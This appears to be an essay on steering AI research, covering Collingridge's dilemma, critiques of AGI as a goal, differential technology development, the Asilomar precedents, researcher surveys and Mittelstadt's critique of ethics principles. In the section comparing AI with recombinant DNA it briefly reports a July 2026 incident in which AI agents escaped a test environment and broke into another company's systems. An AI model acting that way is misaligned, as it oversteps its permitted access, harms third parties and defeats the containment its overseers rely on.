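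According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that are cheap to correct after a mistake, rather than try to make better predictions. That means keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and preferring many small units to a few big ones. He was wary of projects that had long lead times and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle.

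By these standards, the most capable AI systems are partly correctable. The data centres that run them are large, expensive and specialised, but a company can withdraw a model from its own servers in a few hours. If the company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't get the copies back. A developer unsure about a medical model could therefore offer it to a few hospitals through its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights.

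Such trials also weaken the dilemma, because they let developers learn about harms before many people depend on the system. They help only if someone is willing to act on the results. Collingridge thought competition makes this harder, because rivals focus on improving the same design and stop exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling criticised him for saying little about how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence over it.

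### Six problems with aiming at AGI

Several of the leading AI companies are trying to build AGI, although most of the researchers in AAAI's survey did not want to put it first. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper presented at ICML, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued that AGI is a bad goal for the whole field. The sixteen authors included researchers at universities, Google and the AI company Hugging Face. They described six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals. All six affect other AI research too, but the authors thought that talk of AGI makes them worse.

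They called one trap the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they have the same goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. A system that could do most paid work but could never have come up with general relativity might count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under Hassabis's.

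Vague goals also lead to bad science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues gave the example of a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Nobody had shown that this ability had much to do with what people mean by imagination. If researchers don't say beforehand what would count against such a claim, they can interpret almost any result as support for it.

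Another mistake is to treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. Some researchers have proposed measures of "universal intelligence" meant to apply to any system. But calling an ability intelligent, like calling a body healthy, involves a judgment about what is worth having. The paper argues that researchers should make such judgments openly, because people who disagree about them may want AI to do different things for society.

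They used the term "goal lottery" for cases where researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merit. Neural networks, for instance, succeeded in the 2010s partly because hardware that happened to suit them was widely available. Their main example of bad incentives was benchmark chasing, the pursuit of top scores for the money and reputation they bring.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model has memorised 100 of them because they leaked into its training data. The model can solve 60% of such questions when it hasn't seen them, so it gets 540 of the other 900 right and scores 64% overall. A better model that can solve 62% and has seen none of the questions will come second. The better model's developers will then be under pressure to train on similar questions themselves.

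Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that better benchmarks would fix this. The ARC puzzles, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, were partly an attempt to encourage different approaches, but they became another contest that attracted publicity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues somewhat overstated their case when they wrote that benchmark chasing has no engineering, scientific or societal justification. Models that did well on mathematics benchmarks have since proved famous theorems, so the scores were evidence of a real ability, though much weaker evidence that the ability would benefit people.

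"Generality debt" means using a system's flexibility as a reason to put off deciding what it is for. An engineer can test a lift under the loads it will carry, but it's much harder to test a system under its normal operating conditions if its makers say it can learn and act in any environment. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", including doing many kinds of task and handling data unlike anything in training, and people might reasonably want some of these but not others.

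The last trap is excluding people who ought to have a say. Press reports described an agreement under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The authors doubted that aiming at profit would produce the most useful systems, especially for minorities. They also pointed out that few researchers outside large companies can afford the computing power needed for AGI work.

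### What they would put in its place

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more people in choosing them. For example, they suggested spreading computing power more evenly among projects and consulting users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results, and the workers who label training data.

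They proposed "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the overall goal if the field still wants one. This seems open to their own first objection, because uniting behind a word as vague as "benefit" could easily create another illusion of consensus.

They had a partial answer. Researchers already know how to test whether a product meets the needs of patients or customers, and democratic discussion can help settle whose needs should come first. But this makes benefit a useful goal only after people have defined it for a particular project. Their first recommendation therefore seems more valuable than their alternative to AGI.

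They also admitted that a better account of AGI might avoid some of the traps. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed defining levels of AGI, like the standard levels of automation for driverless cars, and linking them to specific risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues replied that many people value AGI because it is a single, unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also thought the word now carries too much hype for careful definitions to remove.

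### The case for solving intelligence first

The main argument for pursuing AGI is that intelligence helps with nearly every other problem. Hassabis made this argument when he was looking for investors in DeepMind in 2010. He recalls the plan as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026).

Hassabis wants to start with what he calls root node problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. His best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had spent decades working out about 150,000 of these shapes with expensive equipment. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them, used it to predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins, and made the results free to researchers. A protein's shape helps explain what it does, so the predictions are useful for studying many diseases. Hassabis hopes for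 similar progress on energy and the climate, and on diseases that mostly affect poorer countries.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can do a lot of good, but it isn't AGI. In their conversation, Hassabis and Manyika discuss the conditions that make a problem suitable for current AI techniques, such as a clear objective and either enough data or a good simulator. Protein folding met these conditions, so AlphaFold's success also supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who wanted researchers to pursue specific goals.

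General-purpose models now provide better evidence for Hassabis's argument. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of code and that several proof-checking programs verified it. But the article raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

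Many problems also have causes besides a shortage of intelligence. Doctors have known how to cure tuberculosis for decades, but it still kills more than a million people a year, largely because patients don't get diagnosed and treated in time. Or suppose a new drug takes three years in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 7.3. AI might also shorten the trials by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients stayed well.

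OpenAI's leaders think researchers can pursue both AGI and benefit. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company wants to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI to use however they choose. They compared AI to electricity, which reached people unevenly but eventually helped transform medicine and ordinary life. They also want to build an automated AI researcher, partly because they think people will need its help to make enough progress on alignment.

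This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a general goal ignores people's different needs. Electricity companies didn't have to decide in advance what each household would do with a socket. But societies had decades to make electricity safe with fuses, wiring rules and inspections. If AI does much of the research on making better AI, as Altman and Pachocki expect within a few years, there may be far less time. Their plan works only if alignment research speeds up at least as much as the development of the systems it is meant to control.

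### Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and the direction of technology

Economists have asked a similar question about jobs. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued that researchers, managers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. A machine can replace a worker if it does everything she does. If it lets her do something new, she becomes more valuable and can ask for a share of the gains, because her employer still needs her. The trap is that workers who lose economic power may also lose political power, and then be unable to change the arrangement.

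Brynjolfsson also thought that imitating people was not ambitious enough. If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues that societies can choose the direction of technology. He and Simon Johnson wrote in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new machines have sometimes raised wages and sometimes mainly enriched their owners, depending on what people decided to build and who had the power to decide. Taxes can influence that choice. In 2020 Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, but equipment and software at about 5%.

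Suppose a worker's time is worth 50 units and a machine that does the same job uses up resources worth 55, so the worker is the better choice for society. If labour is taxed at 25% and the machine at 5%, the worker costs the firm 62.5 and the machine costs 57.75, so the firm buys the machine. Engineers will then find more customers for machines that replace people than they would under equal taxes.

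There is good evidence that inventors respond to such incentives. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices patented more electric and hybrid technology and less combustion-engine technology. Governments can raise fuel prices through taxes, so they can steer research this way without telling engineers which problems to solve. The finding doesn't refute Polanyi, who was writing about basic science, but it suggests that his claim that guidance is nonsensical would be wrong if applied to industrial research.

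The evidence about AI and jobs is less settled. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. As the Turing Trap would predict, the falls were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate work, not in those where they used it mainly for assistance. Critics pointed out that rising interest rates had also reduced hiring by technology companies. That October, Yale University's Budget Lab found no sign that the overall mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. AI systems have improved so much since then that neither result is a safe guide to their effects now.

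Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make the more basic criticism that automating one person's skill can increase what somebody else can do. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt them but allowed many people without it to earn a living by driving. An engineer can't tell from the design alone whether a tool replaces workers or assists them, because it may do both to different people. The direction of technology is still a choice, but "build tools that assist people" is a poor rule unless someone also considers which people a tool will assist.

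Altman and Pachocki seem to share some of Brynjolfsson's concern. They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". But automating AI research is one of OpenAI's three main goals, and researchers' bargaining power inside the company may depend on how far that automation succeeds.

### Building the protection first

Someone who can't say whether a technology will be good on balance may still know which technologies should come before it. This is the idea behind differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommended delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The helpful technologies may defend against the dangerous one, make it safer, or provide a less dangerous substitute, as solar panels do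 for coal-fired power stations. An earlier version of the paper, also from 2022, says the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when Collingridge's dilemma suggests that control is very difficult.

Suppose a hazard, such as a system that lets almost anyone design a dangerous virus, will arrive in year 5, and a defence that stops all such attacks will arrive in year 8. Each year that the hazard exists without the defence, there is a 10% chance of disaster. A government can afford either to speed up the defence by two years or to delay the hazard by one.

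| Choice | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Years without protection | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 | 27% |
| Delay the hazard | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 | 19% |
| Speed up the defence | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 | 10% |
| Do both | Year 6 | Year 6 | 0 | 0% |

Speeding up the defence is better here because it removes two years of risk, while delaying the hazard removes only one. The answer can change if the defence is imperfect. Suppose it stops only 40% of attacks, so that the yearly risk falls from 10% to 6% once it arrives. Having it two years earlier then removes about 8 percentage points of risk, while delaying the hazard by a year removes about 10. With these timings, delay is better whenever the defence stops less than about half of the attacks.

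The two technologies may also depend on the same research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that find weaknesses in software, which can help people repair those weaknesses or exploit them. If work on the defence also brings the hazard forward by a year, to year 4, the gap is two years, no shorter than if the government had chosen delay. If it brings the hazard forward by two years, the gap is still three. Delay can fail in a similar way, because defenders who need to study the hazard before they can stop it may also finish a year later, in year 9.

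AI could make these problems worse if it speeds up some kinds of research more than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it's harder to measure. Human institutions may not speed up much either. A vaccine that an AI system designs in year 6 protects nobody until factories make it and people take it.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin has proposed a related programme called "defensive acceleration". *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* notes that both his idea and Bostrom's rest on assumptions about whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work in every area where an attack could be catastrophic. If there were ten such areas, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of success in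 each, they would have only about a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The paper also accepts that building defences could avoid some of the risks, which makes them worth building but doesn't justify relying on them.

### Choosing projects, measuring success and leaving work undone

Researchers could ask what is preventing people from getting a project's benefit, and whether doing the work in a different order would be safer, without having to predict the project's whole future. A team that has built a system for finding software weaknesses, for example, might give it to the maintainers of widely used programs six months before selling it to anyone else. This would give defenders some time to fix weaknesses before attackers could use the system to find them, though it wouldn't protect programs whose owners never install updates.

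They would also have to measure success where people use the system. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a hospital is choosing between two programs for reading scans. Program A detects 9 of the cancers but also flags 200 healthy patients. Program B detects 8 and flags 30 healthy patients. If the doctors have time to check only 50 of the flagged patients, picked at random, they will find about two cancers among the 209 people A flags. With B they can check all 38 and find eight. A team that cared only about the number of cancers each program detects would still choose A. More doctors, or a program that ranked patients by risk, might let the hospital find more cancers with A, so it needs to test the programs under its own staff's working conditions.

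It's harder to leave work undone, because researchers give up a result they could have published or sold. Polanyi did accept that people could stop whole branches of science, as the Soviet Union stopped genetics for 25 years, though he thought they couldn't shape them. The Soviet case is also a warning, since officials were suppressing good science for political reasons.

Differential technology development gives researchers a more precise test than Weizenbaum's term "obscene" for deciding which research not to do. A laboratory could postpone a project if the project mainly advances a specific hazard, defences against that hazard are some way behind, and the laboratory can name the result that would let the project go ahead. If a rival is three months behind, waiting delays the hazard by at most three months, which is worthwhile if the people building the defences can use that time.

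## The case for guidelines covering the whole field

If only one laboratory postpones a dangerous project, it gains at most the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. If every laboratory that could do the work followed the same rule, the delay could last until defences were ready. This is one reason some researchers want guidelines for the whole field, rather than leaving the matter to individual conscience or the law.

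### Why conscience and law may not be enough

People who refuse harmful work on grounds of conscience are often easy to replace and may lose their jobs. Mittelstadt (2019), who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Oxford, wrote in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that companies' incentives discourage whistleblowing, so people who act well often face serious personal consequences. He thought it unacceptable for people's privacy and autonomy to depend on developers' personal convictions.

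A shared norm could help people who refuse by making them harder to replace. In the earlier example of a surveillance system with a fixed closing date, each month of delay spared 100 people. Suppose the employer can interview four qualified engineers a month. If half of them would take the job, the employer needs two interviews on average, so one refusal delays the launch by half a month and spares 50 people. If the field has a norm against such systems and only one engineer in twenty would take the job, the employer needs twenty interviews on average, so the refusal delays the launch by five months and spares 500 people. The engineer can also tell her manager that her profession doesn't allow the work, which is easier than saying she dislikes it.

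The norm has this effect only if most engineers accept it. If 40% would still take the job, the employer needs an average of 2.5 interviews to fill it, and the refusal spares about 63 people.

A law can bind engineers who reject the norm, but legislators are often slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations, and the act did not enter into force until August 2024. Governments can move faster when they want to. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

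Legislators also depend on specialists to tell them what could go wrong. Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, reports an exchange at a data science conference. A student asked why undergraduates should care about ethics when responsibility would lie with an employer such as Google. The speaker replied that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows exactly what is in it, and gave the example of car software whose safety risks only its builder knew about.

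This is a good reason for specialists to speak up early and help write the rules, but it doesn't show that they should decide which risks other people have to accept. Selman, who supported guidelines, told Conn that policymakers and the public ultimately have to decide questions such as how much control people should have over their data.

The argument for field-level guidelines also assumes, less obviously, that people in the field share an aim. Some rules work without one, such as keeping to the same side of the road, which makes each driver safer. But a rule against a profitable or publishable project requires people to give something up, so they will mostly follow it only if they care about its purpose or if someone can punish them for breaking it. The shared aim can be quite narrow. Scientists may agree that nobody should start an epidemic even if they disagree about what research is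 for.

### The precedent of 1975

Biologists agreed on roughly that aim in the 1970s, and people who want guidelines for AI often cite their example. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Molecules that combine DNA from different sources are called recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Mertz mentioned the plan on a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment.

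Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria, and Cohen and Boyer later obtained the patents on the basic method. The story supports two parts of the argument for guidelines. A specialist noticed the possible danger before anyone else could have, and the person who held back alone fell behind colleagues who went ahead with similar work.

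In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The rest of molecular biology could continue. By most accounts scientists observed the pause, which lasted about seven months.

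It ended with a meeting at Asilomar in February 1975. More than a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists attended, according to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles they adopted: scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and they should match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

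These principles are about as general as most principles for AI, but the participants also sorted experiments into classes and recommended a level of containment for each, so a biologist could look up what equipment her experiment needed. Riskier work required physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The people at Asilomar could not punish anyone who ignored their recommendations, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could, because it paid for much of the research. In 1976 it issued guidelines based on the recommendations, and universities that broke them could lose their grants. American companies that funded their own research did not have to follow them. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientific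 society, played an important part in shaping guidelines in both the United States and Western Europe.

In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi cites this breach as a sign that nobody was regulating the commercial race effectively. But the researchers then destroyed their clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, which suggests that the rules had some influence on them.

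No recombinant organism caused the epidemic people had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented a disaster, because the danger was probably smaller than it had seemed. The episode is better evidence that scientists will accept a pause when it is short, they can tell which experiments it covers, and somebody is about to write rules that will let them resume.

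A treaty would not necessarily have done better. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement between states, took effect a month after the meeting, which individual scientists had organised. The Soviet Union ratified the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

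### How AI differs from recombinant DNA

The most important difference is that no funder has the power over AI that the NIH had over biology. Companies build nearly all the leading models, mostly with their own or their investors' money, so a research agency that withdrew its grants would hardly affect them. Biology had commercial pressures too. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the 1974 pause, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. But the NIH wrote its rules when the industry was just beginning, whereas some AI companies are already among the richest in the world.

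It's also harder to say which AI projects to postpone. Berg and his colleagues could name the genes they were worried about. A general-purpose model may learn both to tutor students and to hack computers in the same training run, and the company training it may not know how well it can hack until testing the finished model. Rule-makers therefore have to use rough indicators, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

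Containment is also less reliable in AI than in biology. A weakened bacterium that escapes down the sink will probably die. AI developers test their systems in isolated computing environments, but in the July 2026 break-in, agents escaped from a test and got into another company's systems. People who steal a model's weights can also copy them perfectly.

In one respect, restraint is easier in AI than it was with recombinant DNA methods. Those methods were cheap, and hundreds of laboratories could soon use them. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, and training requires data centres that are hard to hide. Enforcing a rule for the largest training runs would therefore mean monitoring fewer people than the NIH did, but a government would probably have to do it.

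### How the Asilomar AI Principles were made

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. More than 100 researchers from universities and companies attended, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the purpose was to find the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", so the organisers did not assume there was one.

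The organisers began by reading reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and listing the many views they found about how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, turned the list into draft principles, surveyed the people coming to the Asilomar conference, and then revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the new list, improved some principles, added others, and wrote competing versions of several. Finally, the organisers asked everyone how much they supported each version, and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

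The result was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), an open letter with 23 principles on matters from research funding to superintelligence. The first, discussed earlier, sets the goal of AI research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The fifth is "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The letter has 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

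The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, called most of the principles "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He heard that some people rolled their eyes at the exercise while others nearly came to blows. Selman remembered calmer discussions, and told Conn that most principles sounded good to the people at lunch, who changed the wording of a few.

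### What a 90% threshold selects for

Suppose 100 people are voting on a principle about testing AI models. Sixty think outside testers should have to approve a model before its release, 35 think companies should do their own tests and decide for themselves, and five want no rule.

| Proposed wording | Supporters | Passes at 50% | Passes at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers must approve a model before its release | 60 | Yes | No |
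| Companies must test their own models and decide | 35 | No | No |
| Developers should test models thoroughly before release | 95 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last wording passes at 90%, because the first two groups can each read it as their own view. The vote makes them look united, but they still disagree about who should do the testing.

Under the principle called Capability Caution, researchers should not assume too much about the upper limits of what AI will be able to do, since they don't agree on them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any sort. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He thought this idea distracted people from more urgent problems, such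 as job losses and terrorists who misuse AI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for it. Weld and Yampolskiy would have funded very different research, and the principle gave them no way to decide between their priorities.

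Weld's suspicion about the wording was reasonable, because the principle warns against assuming that AI's abilities have a limit but not against assuming that they have none. AI has advanced so far since 2017 that his view of what was urgent looks less convincing now. But the people at the conference didn't know this would happen, and their vote didn't show whether they expected it.

He fervently hoped to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but he thought the principle that people should avoid one lacked any "operational form". Each country could claim that it was only making its weapons more accurate and that the other was racing.

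The principle against cutting corners on safety has the same weakness. Suppose a company reduces its testing from eight weeks to four just before a rival's launch. It can say that its tests have become more efficient, and outsiders can't easily prove otherwise. Anyone who knew the dates could have seen a breach if the principle had required at least six weeks of testing, but far fewer than 90% of participants would probably have voted for such a requirement.

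The organisers also counted support for each principle separately, so the list doesn't show which ones matter most, which Weld found unsatisfying. For example, a team that discovers an easy way to make AI systems design poisons would have to choose between the transparency principle, which favours publishing, and the safety principle, which favours keeping quiet.

Weld felt torn but signed because he thought the spirit of the principles was right. A high threshold does have advantages. A rule that 40% of researchers reject isn't much of a shared norm, and people who voted for a principle may be embarrassed to oppose it later.

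Public agreement can also reveal views that people have been hiding. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recounts a story from the conference about a young researcher who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out. He later learned that the professor had been secretly studying it too. After a conference where famous colleagues applauded such work, they could presumably have discussed it openly. But Alexander suspected that the conference created an impression of agreement whether or not people agreed.

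A more recent meeting at Asilomar avoided the problem by not holding such a vote. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles itself after more than 100 experts had discussed the subject. A small group like this can write more precise principles, but it can't claim that they are the consensus of a field.

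### What researchers tell surveys

The people at Asilomar were invited and helped write the statements they voted on, so their 90% agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Surveys are a better test of whether the field shares an aim. AAAI surveyed its own community for its 2025 panel. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey by a team at University College London. Earlier, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked thousands of researchers for forecasts.

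| Survey | When | Whom they asked | People in the results | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers since 2020 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| AAAI | 2024–25 | AAAI's community | 475 | None given |

The low response rates matter a good deal. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people, and their 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those they emailed. Two thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. If only half of the people who didn't respond agree, the true figure for everyone emailed is about 51%.

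In AAAI's survey, 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit before the direct pursuit of AGI. This is the best single piece of evidence that researchers share an aim, but the question is as open to interpretation as a vague principle. People who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and people who would accept one in twenty could both choose "acceptable". Respondents also picked which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 77% figure is probably based on fewer than 475 people.

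Other answers suggest that respondents who agree on the aim disagree about how to pursue it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% wanted any AGI that private companies develop to be under public control. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) says that most respondents either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Those who only doubted enforcement might support a halt if their rivals had to stop too.

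The London survey shows more clearly where researchers differ. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This complicates writing a guideline about speed, because people who think AGI is coming anyway may see little point in slowing down. A majority also thought the technology industry has too much influence on research priorities, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

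Researchers agreed more on the specific question of whether companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Only a quarter thought they should, and more than 65% wanted some constraint, such as a right to opt out. Forty-seven per cent of academics and 43% of people in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator. Companies have nonetheless trained many models on public text without asking the people who wrote it. Researchers can therefore largely agree on a norm and still lack the power to make their employers follow it.

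O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents what worried them most about AI, and no answer dominated. About 11% of responses concerned malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues saw this as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

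Grace and colleagues, by contrast, had asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues argued that this framing undermined the value of the findings, because asking for probabilities treated researchers as people with special knowledge of the future and left little room for other ways of thinking about risk.

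The survey answers provide some evidence for this criticism. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. A disaster from one specific cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but such numbers are clearly very rough.

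Grace and colleagues had conceded in their paper that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and that nobody should treat their predictions as reliable, but wrote that the predictions are still one useful piece of evidence. This seems right. If the engineers who built a dam gave it a 5% chance of collapsing, the people living below it would want to know, even if the engineers had never studied forecasting.

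The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she sees misinformation every day. A question that allows only one answer doesn't record her other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control separately, and these made up another 4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues mention two other large surveys. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%. They found that 41% expected both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were mainly positive. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a 2025 report and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation.

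Nearly all researchers seem to want AI to do good, and large majorities want some limits on how companies build it. They disagree about speed, AGI and which dangers come first. They seem to agree enough to support rules on particular practices, such as using people's data, but not a guideline on how fast the whole field should go. Researchers gave these answers between 2023 and early 2025, before AI systems had proved famous conjectures or broken out of test environments, and some will have changed their minds.

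### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many statements of AI ethics resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt argued that similar principles won't work as well in AI, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

Doctors have a common aim, the health of the patient, and a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. A surgeon whose hospital wants her to perform an unnecessary operation can cite that duty. An engineer whose employer wants a chatbot to keep lonely people talking for longer has no comparable duty to the users. His legal duties are to his company, whose directors have duties to its shareholders.

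Doctors have a long professional history and have revised their standards after scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and often never meet the people their systems affect. Mittelstadt noted that the codes of the main computing societies are short and theoretical compared with the American Medical Association's.

The next gap is in methods for turning principles into decisions, which hospitals have in the form of ethics committees and past cases. AI developers work from principles such as "fairness", which people can sincerely interpret in conflicting ways. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for loans, and a bank knows that 80 from the first town and 60 from the second would repay. It could lend to exactly those people, or it could lend to 70 from each town so that applicants from both have the same chance of getting a loan. The second policy refuses ten people who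 would have repaid and lends to ten who won't. Both policies are fair in some sense, so the bank can't choose between them using only the principle that lending should be fair.

Finally, medicine has stronger penalties than computing. A negligent doctor can lose the licence she needs to earn her living, while someone expelled from a computing society can go on working as before.

These contrasts are a strong argument against relying on principles alone, as Mittelstadt's title suggests, but a weaker one against having principles at all, because medicine didn't always have these advantages. Doctors who wanted enforceable standards had to define them first. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, when few states seriously regulated who could practise, and most states introduced modern licensing laws only from the 1870s onwards.

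Medical history also shows how badly a code can fail without enforcement. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 required researchers to get the consent of the people they experimented on. Yet in the Tuskegee study, American government researchers kept observing black men with syphilis until 1972 without telling them their diagnosis or treating them. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, after a journalist exposed the study.

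Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. This would strengthen an engineer's refusal, because she could say that she would lose her licence for doing the work. Licensing would be difficult to apply to large teams, though, and AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, so a licence would probably have to cover the people who approve a system for use. A careful, licensed engineer could also still work on a product that nobody should sell, and Mittelstadt warned that codes for individuals draw attention away from companies whose whole business is harmful.

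### Whether guidelines keep laws away

Critics also accuse companies of adopting guidelines to prevent legislation. According to Mittelstadt, developers give up nothing by signing a vague code, and doing so improves their reputation and gives policymakers a reason not to regulate.

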